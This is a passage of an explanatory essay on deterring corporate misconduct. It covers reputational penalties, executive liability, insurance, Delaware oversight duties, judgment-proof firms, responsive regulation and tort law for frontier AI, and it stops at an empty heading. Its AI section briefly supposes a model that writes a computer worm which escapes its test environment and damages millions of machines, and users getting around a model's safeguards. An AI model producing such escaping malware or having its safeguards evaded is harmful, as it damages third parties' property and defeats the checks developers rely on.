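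Harm to outsiders can still cost a firm money if customers care enough to boycott it, or if employees care enough to leave or ask for more pay to stay. It is much less clear how often this happens on a scale that matters. Griffith University's *When scandal doesn’t hurt enough* describes research on corporate misconduct in Japan, where customers reacted quickly and profitability fell. But the effect weakened as a company went through more scandals, perhaps because customers had few alternatives or had come to expect bad behavior. Reputational loss may therefore deter repeat offenders less than other firms.

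Companies can also win back goodwill without helping the people they hurt. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues found that after serious violations, such as oil spills and major labor lawsuits, firms took more steps to improve their image, but these typically did nothing for the victims. The steps targeted consumers regardless of the type of violation, and share prices rose in response. Firms that took more of them improved less in their later penalties. After environmental violations, firms also courted employees and shareholders, which suggests that managers thought both groups cared about pollution.

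Data breaches are a useful test of the effects of reputational damage because the victims are often the firm's own customers and a hacker, rather than a manager, chooses the timing. *Hacking Corporate Reputations* uses breaches to examine who reacts when a firm's reputation suffers and what the firm does to repair it. Breaches don't fully isolate the effect of reputation, though, since investors may also learn from them that the firm's computer systems need expensive work.

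Human rights abuses usually hurt people far from the firm's customers, and it is unknown whether and when bad publicity about them actually damages a firm's reputation, according to Engelen, Enneking and colleagues (2025) in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations*. They note that people nevertheless often assume such publicity helps prevent abuses. In research summarized by Mirova, investors responded more strongly to news about companies' social conduct if it had clear financial relevance, as a lawsuit does. That is what one would expect if harm to outsiders affects share prices mainly through the law.

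### Why the published figures may be too high

Researchers find it easier to publish a striking result than a dull one. Suppose share prices truly fall by 1% on average after a certain kind of misconduct, and ten teams each study a small sample. By luck, some will find a fall of 3% and others will find none. If journals mostly print the 3% results, the average of the published studies will be too high.

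*Financial Crime and Punishment* (2024), a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others), found serious publication bias of this kind in the research on how investors punish financial crime. After correcting for the bias, it still found that share prices fall on news of financial crime. But it interpreted the fall as a sign that investors had learned something new, which is a weaker finding than a large reputational penalty. Armour and colleagues mention another reason for caution, which is that a large study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith recorded smaller reputational losses than earlier research. They suggest that the study may have included less serious cases.

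The meta-analysis also found that markets react especially harshly to accounting fraud and to crimes in common-law countries such as the United States. The study of 585 American firms with false accounts covers the kind of case in which one would expect the largest losses, so it would be a mistake to apply its multiple of 7.5 to corporate misconduct in general, or even to all misconduct against customers. Still, the contrast between trading partners and outsiders doesn't depend on the exact multiple.

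### Whether the prospect of losing reputation deters anyone

All of the firms in these studies had already misbehaved, so the losses they risked had not deterred them. Reputation may still deter misconduct, because the firms with the most to lose may have behaved well and so never appeared in the data. The measured losses may even be smaller than those that kept other firms honest. Event studies can't measure how much misconduct was prevented. To do that, researchers would have to compare how often firms with more and less reputation at stake break the rules, including firms that regulators never catch.

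Karpoff and colleagues report that few firms in their sample were repeat offenders. Punishment may have deterred the surviving firms, but many others may never have had the chance to reoffend, since 34% of the firms filed for bankruptcy during the study period.

A firm weighing misconduct has to multiply the reputational loss, however large, by the chance that the truth comes out. Karpoff and colleagues know of no solid figure for how often regulators catch firms that falsify their accounts. As a very rough guide, they note that there were about 40% as many enforcement actions as firms that restated their accounts, but this misses any fraud that nobody corrected. In the $850 million example, the firm should hold back if it puts the chance of discovery above about 6%, so an executive who thinks the chance is 5% would still go ahead. Karpoff and colleagues also warn that executives who underestimate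 the value of reputation will spend too little on keeping their accounts accurate.

Finally, shareholders bear these losses. The chief executive in the earlier example owns 1% of the shares and gets a $1 million bonus if the firm goes ahead. If regulators caught the firm, the fine and the $750 million of lost reputation would reduce the value of her shares by $8 million. Even with the bonus, going ahead would leave her $200,000 worse off on average, so she would have a slight reason to refuse even if the board never dismissed anyone. But none of this would deter her if she expected to sell her shares and leave before the news broke.

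## The case for penalties on executives themselves

An executive can escape the firm's losses by selling her shares and leaving, so many lawyers want the law to punish her directly. In *No Soul to Damn*, Coffee (1981) explained why penalties on the firm alone so often fail, though he thought prosecutors should pursue the firm and the individual together.

### Where a fine on the firm falls

Coffee argued that moderate fines don't deter, while severe ones pass through the company to mostly blameless people, an effect he called "overspill." Shareholders are hurt first, but a penalty that threatens the firm's survival also hurts its staff. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, and most of the employees who lost their jobs had nothing to do with the case. Hamdani and Klement, who cite Andersen as an example of a conviction's effects, argue that such harsh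 penalties can even discourage professional firms from monitoring their own people.

Judges sometimes hold back from punishing companies because innocent people would bear the penalty. In 1967, a federal appeals court refused for this reason to award punitive damages against the drug maker Richardson-Merrell, which had suppressed evidence of side effects from its drug MER/29. By one estimate, a two-year delay in withdrawing the drug brought in an extra $7 million.

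Even when no affordable fine is large enough to deter, Coffee pointed out, the threat of prison can still deter an individual.

Shareholders may be less innocent than they were in 1981. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Behind the Corporate Curtain Shareholders Not So Innocent*, Coffee now stresses that institutions hold over 70% of the stock of large American companies on average, and that the three largest asset managers hold over 23%. Such large owners could insist on better controls, so it seems fairer to make them pay when controls fail. It is less certain that they will insist, because a fund with stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to study how one of them runs its chemical plants.

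### A manager's own odds

Coffee's deeper objection is that a crime can be worth the risk to a manager even when it isn't worth the risk to the firm. In his example, a crime has a 40% chance of being detected, which is probably too high for the firm. But a manager who obeys the law has a 50% chance of missing his profit target and losing his job, so the crime may look safer to him.

Suppose that losing his job would cost this manager $2 million, that the crime would be sure to save his target, and that he would certainly lose his job if regulators caught him. Obeying the law then costs him $1 million on average, and breaking it costs him $800,000. A larger fine on the firm changes neither figure. A personal fine of more than $500,000 would stop him, because

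0.4 × ($2 million + $500,000) = $1 million

Supporters of corporate fines argue that fines lead firms to police their own managers. Coffee doubted that this would always work, because managers can hide some misconduct even from their employer, and a firm that expects to pay only part of the penalty will not look very hard.

Coffee thought that most corporate crime starts at the lower and middle levels of management. A head office might tell a division to raise profits by 15% and leave the method to the manager in charge. In one of his examples, a chemical company dumped mercury into the Niagara River, apparently because the plant's manager feared that the company would close the already obsolete plant rather than pay the cost of complying with the rules. In another, Ford engineers tampered with cars during government emissions tests, and the company paid $7 million in penalties. Coffee doubted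 that senior management had approved the tampering, even tacitly, because nobody could have rigged such tests for long without getting caught.

Bad news also often fails to reach the executives of large organizations. Coffee cites research suggesting that people speak candidly within their work group but edit what they tell their superiors. Engineers who know that a product is dangerous may therefore never tell the executives who could withdraw it. This makes executives hard to convict, because many corporate crimes require proof that the defendant acted knowingly or willfully.

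### Leaving before the penalty arrives

Senior executives may have less to fear from a single missed target, but many can expect to leave before a penalty is imposed. The chief executive in the earlier example would lose $700,000 on average by going ahead if the board dismissed her whenever regulators caught the firm. If half of all detections came after she had sold her shares and left, her chance of dismissal would fall from 20% to 10%, and she would gain $400,000 on average. Doubling the firm's fine to $200 million would reduce that gain by only $100,000.

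The 2008 financial crisis showed how much executives can take out of a firm before it fails. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) tested many commentators' assumption that the leaders of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers lost nearly everything along with their banks, and so could not have had an incentive to take excessive risks. It used the banks' SEC filings to add up what the top five executives at each bank received from cash bonuses and from selling shares and options between 2000 and 2008.

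| Top five executives, in January 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800m | about $600m |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | over $300m | over $150m |
| Sales of shares and options, 2000–2008 | about $1.1bn | about $850m |
| Total cash taken out | about $1.4bn | about $1bn |

Shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money, while the executives took out far more than their holdings had been worth at the start. The totals for the executives are probably too low, since Bebchuk and colleagues generally counted pay as zero for years in which a bank had not disclosed it. Neither bank took back any bonuses, although later losses reversed the results that had justified them.

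The executives also lost heavily. Bear Stearns's chairman got $61 million for his remaining shares, which had been worth $963 million at their peak. Lehman's chief executive lost $931 million on paper. Bebchuk and colleagues infer that the executives did not see the collapse coming, since otherwise they would have sold all their shares. They conclude that the pay gave executives an incentive to chase short-term results at the risk of a large loss later, but they don't claim to have shown that this incentive drove the decisions. The losses also suggest that personal penalties have limits, because even the prospect of losing more than $900 million does not restrain someone who thinks it won't happen.

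### What a fine on the employee adds

In their theory of fines, Polinsky and Shavell generally leave the firm to discipline its staff. In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (1993), they worked out when that fails. In their example, an accident would do $500,000 of harm. Taking care costs an employee the equivalent of $2,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, which prevents $15,000 of expected harm.

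The firm has to pay for any accident, so it wants him to be careful, but it can't observe whether he is. The most it can do is withhold his entire pay if an accident happens. To accept the job, he needs to expect $30,000 after the cost of taking care, so his wage w must satisfy

0.99w − $2,000 = $30,000

This gives a wage of $32,323. If he is careless, he can expect 0.96 × $32,323, or about $31,030, which is more than the $30,000 he gets by being careful. So even the threat of losing all his pay doesn't make him careful.

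Now suppose that the state also fines him $100,000 after an accident. His wage has to rise to $33,333 to compensate him for that risk. Carelessness would leave him with

0.96 × $33,333 − 0.04 × $100,000 = $28,000

He would still expect $30,000 by being careful, so he takes care.

The fine also lowers the firm's cost of wages and liability, from $50,000 to $38,000 per employee, because the firm saves more from the drop in accidents than it spends on higher wages. Polinsky and Shavell would cut the firm's own liability to $400,000, so that the firm and the employee together pay exactly the $500,000 of harm. Otherwise the firm would pay for part of the harm twice, once in damages and again in wages, and its product would cost too much.

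They assume that the state can take more from an employee than his employer can. An employer that sues has to find the employee's assets, and the employee won't go to jail if he fails to pay. A court that imposes a criminal fine can jail him for not paying, which gives him a strong reason to use up his savings and borrow from relatives. If even the criminal fine doesn't make him careful enough, a prison sentence may be worthwhile, provided it doesn't cost society too much.

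Polinsky and Shavell prefer to punish employees only when they have been careless, while making the firm pay for every accident. An employee can then avoid the whole penalty by meeting the required standard of care, which gives him a stronger incentive than a penalty he might have to pay even if he met it. If courts make no mistakes, employees take care and never pay, so the firm should be liable for the full $500,000.

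All this depends on the employee paying the fine himself. If his employer reimburses the $100,000, he again risks only his pay and has no reason to be careful.

### How companies and insurers pay instead

In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) measured how well indemnification and D&O insurance protect outside directors, who sit on a company's board without managing the company. They looked for every case between 1980 and 2005 in which an outside director of a public company had personally paid damages or legal fees without reimbursement. They searched news reports and court decisions, and because it was often unclear who had paid a settlement, they also interviewed senior lawyers at 91 law firms, along with insurers, brokers and regulators.

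Black and colleagues found 13 cases, ten of which involved failures of oversight. By comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone. Very few such suits reach a verdict. They found only 37 securities trials that ended in a judgment. In only one did an outside director have to pay damages, and the investment bank he had founded paid them for him.

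Nearly all the suits that are not dismissed end in a settlement. The company and its insurer usually pay for it, and the defendants admit nothing. Settling benefits the directors because a court might find that they had acted in bad faith, which could prevent the company from reimbursing them. It also benefits the plaintiffs, who get their money sooner and avoid the risk of losing at trial.

Black and colleagues describe a "perfect storm" in which directors might still have to pay with their own money: the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed what it and its insurance can cover, the legal claim is unusually strong, and the people at fault are wealthy enough to be worth pursuing. WorldCom and Enron came close to meeting these conditions. Twelve WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million in total, and ten Enron directors paid $13 million, plus $1.5 million over employees' retirement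 savings. In both cases, the lead plaintiff insisted that the directors pay something themselves.

Most of the other directors who paid had too little insurance or none. In the 1980s, some Silicon Valley companies went without insurance, hoping to be less attractive to sue. But plaintiffs' lawyers couldn't tell who was insured until they had sued. When investors sued one such company, Ramtek, two of its directors paid $300,000 plus their legal fees. Baldwin-United sold directors' insurance but had never bought any for its own board, whose members had to pay for their own defense.

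Politics also helps protect directors from having to pay damages themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for selling their company without informing themselves properly. The Delaware legislature soon let companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness. In a companion article on policy, Black and colleagues write that market and political forces have repeatedly restored almost complete protection after threats to it, and suggest this may be justified. According to *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, which covers several countries, directors elsewhere also face very little risk of paying personally, despite large differences in law.

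Laws that punish companies may help managers. Khanna (2004), in *Corporate Crime Legislation*, asks why legislatures have passed so many laws against corporate crime when companies should be good at lobbying against them. One possible answer is that prosecuting a company satisfies public anger while its managers avoid prosecution.

These results are weaker evidence about executives than about outside directors, who usually learn of misconduct late if at all. Black and colleagues did not count payments by executives, but they came across some. The founder of Symbol Technologies, who was its chief executive during part of an alleged fraud, paid $4 million. At the energy company Independent Energy, the former chief executive paid most of a $2 million contribution to a settlement. Black and colleagues also left out insider trading, for which liability is a serious risk.

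### The board's duty to monitor

Delaware law does make directors personally responsible for some failures of supervision. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, the Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, said that a board must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches it. Under later decisions, directors are liable if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignore its warnings, but not if they are merely careless. A director who breaches this duty has acted in bad faith, so the protection that the legislature introduced after *Van Gorkom* does not apply.

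For more than twenty years, courts dismissed almost all such claims before trial. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed. Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people had died. Food safety was the central legal risk for a company that made only ice cream, yet according to the complaint, the board had no committee for it, no regular schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had dealt with food inspectors, but the court held that this did not excuse the board from having a system of its own.

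In 2021, the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX, in which 346 people died. In 2023, it held that executives owe the same kind of duty as directors within their own areas of responsibility. Most of these claims still fail early. The directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement in the Boeing case. So far, the duty has probably affected boards mainly by making them keep better records and form safety committees, and by exposing their emails and minutes when they don't.

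The *Caremark* duty also does little about risks that are legal. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages, because it saw the claim as a complaint about business judgment rather than illegal conduct. A board that knowingly approves a dangerous but lawful product may therefore face little risk of liability under *Caremark*.

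### What happens to managers who get caught

Insurance can pay an executive's damages, but it can't protect them from losing their career or going to prison. *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed all 2,206 people whom American authorities identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions over false accounts between 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of those were explicitly fired. They also lost money on their own shares, paid fines to the SEC and faced restrictions on future employment. 28% faced criminal charges, and the prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

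These consequences are much harsher than those for outside directors. But they apply only to people the authorities named, and an executive who kept the evidence away from herself would not appear in the data. Some cases also lasted years, and some of these managers would have left in that time anyway. Studies of chief executives at firms with serious misreporting have found turnover rates as far apart as 29% and 88%.

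Karpoff and colleagues found that dismissal was more likely when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the firm was better governed. False accounts harm a firm's own investors, so its board has a strong reason to act. Pollution typically costs shareholders only about as much as the legal penalties, so a board may be less likely to dismiss the manager who caused it. A board also can't easily dismiss a founder who controls it.

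Most of these cases also date from a time when enforcement was tougher. According to the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor, shifting enforcement priorities eased the consequences of misreporting after 2003. Prosecutors increasingly reached agreements with companies to delay or avoid a trial, often without charging any executives. In a 2013 survey, 60% of chief financial officers said firms misreport because they expect nobody to find out.

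### Whether personal exposure changes conduct

A better test of deterrence is whether managers behave differently after the law makes them more or less exposed to penalties. Harsh treatment of some managers after the fact doesn't prove that the threat deters others.

A 2001 Nevada law protected directors and officers of companies incorporated there from damages unless they had committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. The law professor Michal Barzuza and the finance professor David Smith found that Nevada companies were more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct, which is what one would expect if liability deters. But companies choose where to incorporate, and executives who already planned to cut corners may have picked Nevada for its protection, so much of the difference could have existed without the law.

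Clawbacks put more of an executive's money at risk by letting the company recover pay it has already given. They would have mattered at Bear Stearns and Lehman, where executives kept every bonus. American stock exchanges now require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on incorrect accounts, even if the executive did nothing wrong. Some companies had adopted clawbacks voluntarily before that. The accounting researcher Lilian Chan and her colleagues found that these companies then had to correct their accounts less often, but their managers turned to other ways of raising reported profits, such as cutting research spending. The companies may also have been improving their controls in other ways, which could explain some of the drop in corrections.

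Britain went further with its Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016. After the financial crisis, regulators found it hard to blame any one banker for a failure because many decisions went through committees. Under the regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can punish managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. This addresses the problem Coffee described, since executives can no longer avoid responsibility just by not knowing about a breach.

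Penalties under the regime have been few and fairly small. After a failed computer migration in 2018 locked TSB customers out of their accounts, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer £81,620. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, the great majority of firms it surveyed said that behavior had improved. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own regulator. Managers may also take more care simply because they know which failures they will be held responsible for, in which case the small number of fines would matter less.

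The evidence from all three is consistent with some deterrence, but none of it comes close to a controlled experiment. It also covers false accounts more fully than accidents or pollution, which are harder to count.

### Scapegoats, caution and concealment

If the law punishes only individuals, a company may hand over a junior employee and carry on as before. The plant manager who dumped the mercury was guilty, but his replacement would have faced the same obsolete plant and probably the same pressure. A company can also plead guilty to protect individuals. Coffee mentions a tentative deal in 1980 in which the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas would have pleaded guilty in return for prosecutors dropping charges against individuals. The company's founder rejected it.

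This is partly why he wanted prosecutors to pursue both at once. They can use the same evidence against both, often in the same trial, and each defendant has a reason to implicate the others. A former general counsel of the conglomerate Gulf and Western, for instance, pleaded guilty and received probation after agreeing to testify against the company.

Personal penalties can also make executives too cautious, because an executive usually receives only a small part of what a good decision earns the firm. Suppose a new product would earn a firm $50 million and has a 5% chance of causing $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so the product is worth making. But if an executive would earn a $500,000 bonus from the product and lose $20 million if it caused the harm, her expected penalty would be $1 million, twice her bonus, and she would turn it down. Punishing her only for carelessness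 solves this in theory, but courts judge the decision after the accident, when the danger looks more obvious than it did at the time, so she may still refuse for fear of being wrongly punished.

Good candidates may also decline the job. Black and colleagues report that fear of liability has long been a leading reason why people turn down board seats, even though the risk of paying anything is tiny. Raising that risk could make recruitment harder. But the fear is also evidence that a penalty can influence people even when they rarely pay it, and directors who accept a seat may be more careful because they overestimate the risk.

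Concealment seems harder to solve. Managers already edit bad news before passing it up, and the threat of prison gives them more reason to bury a safety report or never commission one. Executives who are liable for what they know may also choose not to ask. Polinsky and Shavell's example avoids this problem because everyone can see when an accident has happened. When harm takes years to appear, as with a slow leak or a drug's side effects, the employees who know about it early are often the ones who would be punished for it. A firm can offer them leniency for speaking up, as the law does for firms that report themselves, but prosecutors do not have to honor that offer.

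## The case for supervision before harm occurs

Prison, fines and reputational loss all come after the misconduct, and often after the harm. Advocates of supervision want the state to act earlier. An inspector can check a plant's safety equipment, and an independent auditor can check a firm's tests and records. Under a licensing system, a firm needs permission before it starts, and a regulator can be given the power to close a dangerous operation before it hurts anyone. Most advocates would keep fines and damages as well, but argue that these can't deter enough risk-taking on their own, mainly because a firm can't lose more than it owns.

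### Harms larger than the firm

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this limit affects safety. In his model, someone whose activity might injure others chooses an amount of care, x, measured in money. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident causes a loss of L. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)L

More care is worthwhile until the last dollar of it reduces expected losses by exactly a dollar. An injurer who has to pay for every accident, and can afford to, chooses this amount because society's cost is also his own. But an injurer whose assets, y, are smaller than L can lose only y. If he is indifferent to risk, he minimizes

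x + p(x)y

He therefore takes too little care. The less he owns, the less care he takes, and if he owns little enough, he takes none.

Suppose a plant has a 2% chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm, and a $30 million precaution would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution prevents expected harm of

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

But if the firm has only $1 billion in assets, the precaution saves it

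0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

The firm skips the precaution, although it would bring society a net gain of $70 million. Only a firm with more than $3 billion would find it worth buying. Larger damages don't help, because even if a court doubled them to $20 billion, this firm would still lose at most $1 billion.

The firm may also open a plant whose total costs to society exceed its earnings. Suppose the plant would earn $50 million before precautions and damages. Without the precaution, it would cause $200 million of expected harm. With it, the precaution and the remaining harm would together cost $130 million. But the firm expects to pay only $20 million in damages, so it opens the plant, skips the precaution and makes $30 million on average. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars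 in losses.

As with penalties on employees, the incentive is stronger if courts hold firms liable only for negligence (failing to take proper care). The precaution then removes the whole risk of damages instead of half of it. A firm with $2 billion in assets would save $40 million in expected damages, compared with $20 million under strict liability, so it would spend the $30 million on the precaution only under the negligence rule. The firm with $1 billion would skip the precaution under either rule.

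A firm that couldn't pay for an accident has little reason to buy insurance. If a firm with $1 billion in assets bought $10 billion of coverage, nine-tenths of the premium would go toward damages it would never have paid. Governments can make insurance compulsory, which is one of several ways to raise the limit on liability.

Pommey (2026) shows that when an employer and employee may be unable to pay a penalty, it also matters how the penalty is split between them.

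### The deterrence trap

The necessary fine can exceed a firm's wealth even when the harm is modest, because it has to make up for a low chance of detection. Coffee called this the "deterrence trap." In his example, a corporation worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8% chance of getting caught. To cancel out the gain, the fine would have to be

$1 million ÷ 0.08 = $12.5 million

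If the chance of detection is below 10%, the corporation can't pay a fine large enough to deter it. Paying in installments doesn't solve the problem, because a delayed fine costs the firm less unless the court charges high interest. Banks are also unlikely to lend much to a company that a court has just convicted.

How often firms fall into this trap depends on how easily they can hide misconduct. Coffee thought economists had paid too much attention to price-fixing, which is hard to keep secret because it can involve dozens of firms. A single firm can conceal a safety violation much more easily, and people who used a toxic product may never find out it was dangerous. Coffee expected some crimes to bring in $10 million or more with less than a 10% chance of detection, so deterring them would require fines above $100 million. He doubted many companies could pay that much. This seems too pessimistic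 about the largest companies, but a small contractor handling dangerous waste could easily be in the trap.

The deterrent effect of fines and damages also depends on how likely executives think an accident is. Coffee cites role-playing experiments in which businesspeople took more risk in small groups than alone, perhaps because groups feel more able to overcome difficulties. Groups can also become more cautious, so this evidence is not strong.

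### Fining the missing precaution

As in Polinsky and Shavell's example of the substandard tank, a regulator that acts before the accident can use much smaller penalties. It can order every plant to take the $30 million precaution and fine those that don't. By skipping it, the firm with $1 billion saves $30 million and expects to pay $10 million more in damages, so it comes out $20 million ahead. If inspectors would catch it half the time, any fine above $40 million removes that advantage:

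0.5 × $40 million = $20 million

The firm can afford $40 million, although it could never pay for the accident.

A firm can comply with a rule about equipment and still open a plant that should stay closed. With the precaution in place, the plant earns $20 million and the firm expects to pay $10 million in damages, so it opens the plant despite $100 million of expected harm. A regulator could refuse a license, or the government could charge a tax equal to the expected harm. Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that such a tax, like regulation, doesn't require the firm to have substantial assets. Either way, officials need to know roughly how dangerous the plant is.

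### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) used four considerations to choose between the two approaches. The first is this need for information.

| | Favors liability | Favors regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | The firm | The regulator |
| Ability to pay | The firm could pay for the harm | The harm could exceed the firm's assets |
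| Chance of escaping a suit | Victims can tell who harmed them | The harm is slow, widespread or hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare and inspections expensive | Inspections are cheap compared with lawsuits |

Liability is well suited to a homeowner who cuts down a tree beside a neighbor's house. She knows more about the tree than any official, she can probably pay for a broken roof, and the neighbor will know whom to sue. Sending an inspector to every tree would also be impractical. By contrast, people who develop cancer decades after a factory polluted their water may not know the cause, and the factory's owner may no longer exist. A health agency may also know more about the chemical than a small manufacturer does. Shavell concluded that the law's choices between liability and regulation were broadly sensible, and that serious hazards to health or the environment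 should be directly constrained.

Liability's cost advantage over regulation is smaller than it looks. Courts act only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. But by several estimates that Shavell cites, the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive.

When some tests favor regulation and others favor liability, there is a case for using both. A regulator that can't tell a dangerous plant from a safer one has to set the same standard for each. Liability gives the owner of the dangerous plant a reason to go beyond that standard, at least if the owner can pay. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) concludes that it is generally best to combine the two. Neither reduces risk appropriately alone, because the regulator lacks knowledge and some injurers escape suit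 or can't pay.

### Starting with persuasion

A regulator that can close a plant still has to decide when to do so. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite argued that American regulation was often ineffective, even though it was more adversarial in tone than regulation elsewhere. They wanted regulators to combine persuasion with punishment and respond to how each firm behaves. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls their approach arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement.

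They pictured the approach as a pyramid, with the mildest and most common measures at the bottom. An inspector who finds a faulty valve first explains the danger and asks the firm to replace it. If the firm does, the matter ends. If it refuses, the regulator might send a formal warning, then impose a fine, then prosecute, and finally revoke the firm's license. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) summarizes the rule as trying the least intrusive acceptable response first and escalating only if it fails.

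Persuasion takes little of inspectors' time, so they can spend more of it on the worst firms. It also works better when firms know what will happen if they refuse to comply. The threat of losing a license can deter some firms that have too little cash for fines to deter them (Coffee's deterrence trap), because they would lose future profits. The approach also fits a finding Braithwaite considers credible, that inspections and mixtures of measures reduce corporate crime (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016).

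Braithwaite later added ways to encourage good conduct. On his website, *responsive regulation* describes helping industry leaders raise their own standards, then pulling the laggards up toward them. For poor countries, where the state may be too weak to take on a powerful corporation, he proposes "networked escalation," in which a regulator gets support from other organizations.

If regulators respond to a first violation only with persuasion, a firm can put off spending the $30 million until an inspector arrives. That may be acceptable for a slow leak, which the firm can still repair. It is much less acceptable if the first accident could kill thousands of people, so for such dangers it makes more sense to require a license from the start.

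### Tort law as a stopgap for AI

The same argument has come up over frontier AI. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give tort law, which lets people sue for harm from careless or dangerous activities, an important but "subsidiary" role. If they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation. But when they wrote, the United States had little if any regulation of frontier AI development, while tort law already applied to developers and so could serve as a stopgap.

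In one example, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages property on millions of machines. The developer may have to pay for the damage if it took too little care to contain the worm. This is a relatively easy case because investigators could presumably trace the worm to its source. But if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

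Other harms are too large or too diffuse for a lawsuit. Judges sometimes limit liability when damages would be enormous, and no court can collect more than the developer has. Election interference may do serious damage without injuring any particular person or property. Claims can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable ones settle before then, so developers may wait a long time to learn what courts consider reasonable care.

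van der Merwe and colleagues also worry about a version of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Suppose five developers could each release a similar model that would earn $1 billion and do $2 billion of expected harm. They estimate the harm at $0.8 billion, $1.5 billion, $2 billion, $2.5 billion and $3.2 billion. These estimates are right on average, and each developer expects to pay for all the harm it causes. Four of them hold back, but the most optimistic one releases its model. A rule that applies to all five doesn't depend on their own estimates.

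Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep tort law as a supplement even after regulation is in place. Courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so the prospect of a lawsuit adds to the penalty for breaking it. Developers who obey the rule can usually still be held liable, which gives them a reason to do more than the minimum.

### What regulators don't know

Critics of supervision reply that it gives decisions to people who know too little. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute argues that government regulators generally don't have better information, often lack the best prediction tools, and don't earn more for doing their job well. Markets don't discipline them either. This criticism seems to apply especially to supervision of frontier AI, because developers can study their models for months before an outsider sees them.

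In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil makes a strong case for liability on the grounds that no regulator can write rules that would make frontier AI safe, short of banning models above a certain level of capability, because nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably safe. He believes engineers do know how to run a nuclear plant safely, but he still blames detailed regulation, together with a cap on liability, for almost entirely stifling nuclear power, which has been much safer than coal.

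A developer might run all the usual safety tests while its engineers still suspect that users will get around the safeguards. If the rules require only those tests, the developer can release the model. The threat of a negligence suit probably wouldn't stop it either, because courts tend to ask narrow questions. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, as the law already does to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. The developer would have to pay for any harm the model caused, even if it had followed best practice, so it would have a reason to act on its engineers' doubts and perhaps delay the release.

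A second objection is that firms can capture their regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge this risk and think courts may be harder to capture, because a company would have to influence many judges in many states rather than one agency. But companies can also lobby legislatures to limit lawsuits, as American industries have long done. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give public interest groups a role in regulation, which could at least make capture harder to hide.

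Regulators can also be slow. An agency that takes three years to write a rule about AI may finish it after developers have moved on to different methods. A court can judge each case on its facts without having predicted the technology. Lawsuits also take a long time, which reduces this advantage, but developers may take more care as soon as they see that they could be sued.

Liability for negligence can also discourage developers from studying risks, much as large fines can discourage internal audits. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, which would also give regulators some of the information they lack.

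A firm's superior knowledge also does little good if the firm has too little to lose. The owner of the plant in the earlier example may know exactly how much harm the $30 million precaution would prevent, and still skip it. In 2024, the AI developer Anthropic told California lawmakers that it preferred to deter companies by holding them responsible for actual catastrophes, rather than enforce rules before any harm occurred. Weil generally agreed but objected that this would not work for the worst risks. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and an accident that killed a million people would already bankrupt the developer, leaving it no added financial reason to prevent a deadlier one.

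His main answer is to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He accepts that if such accidents turn out to be rare, a system of advance approval, like the one for new drugs, may be needed as a backstop. The regulator would then need experts who could check a developer's claims, and it would have to recruit them from a small field in which many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention these ties as a problem for expert testimony in court.

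## Whether fines on firms reduce violations

Regulators usually have to threaten a fine when persuasion fails. The formula for an ideal fine assumes that firms respond to the amount they expect to pay, and researchers have tested that assumption by comparing how often firms break the rules under stricter and laxer enforcement.

### What the reviews found

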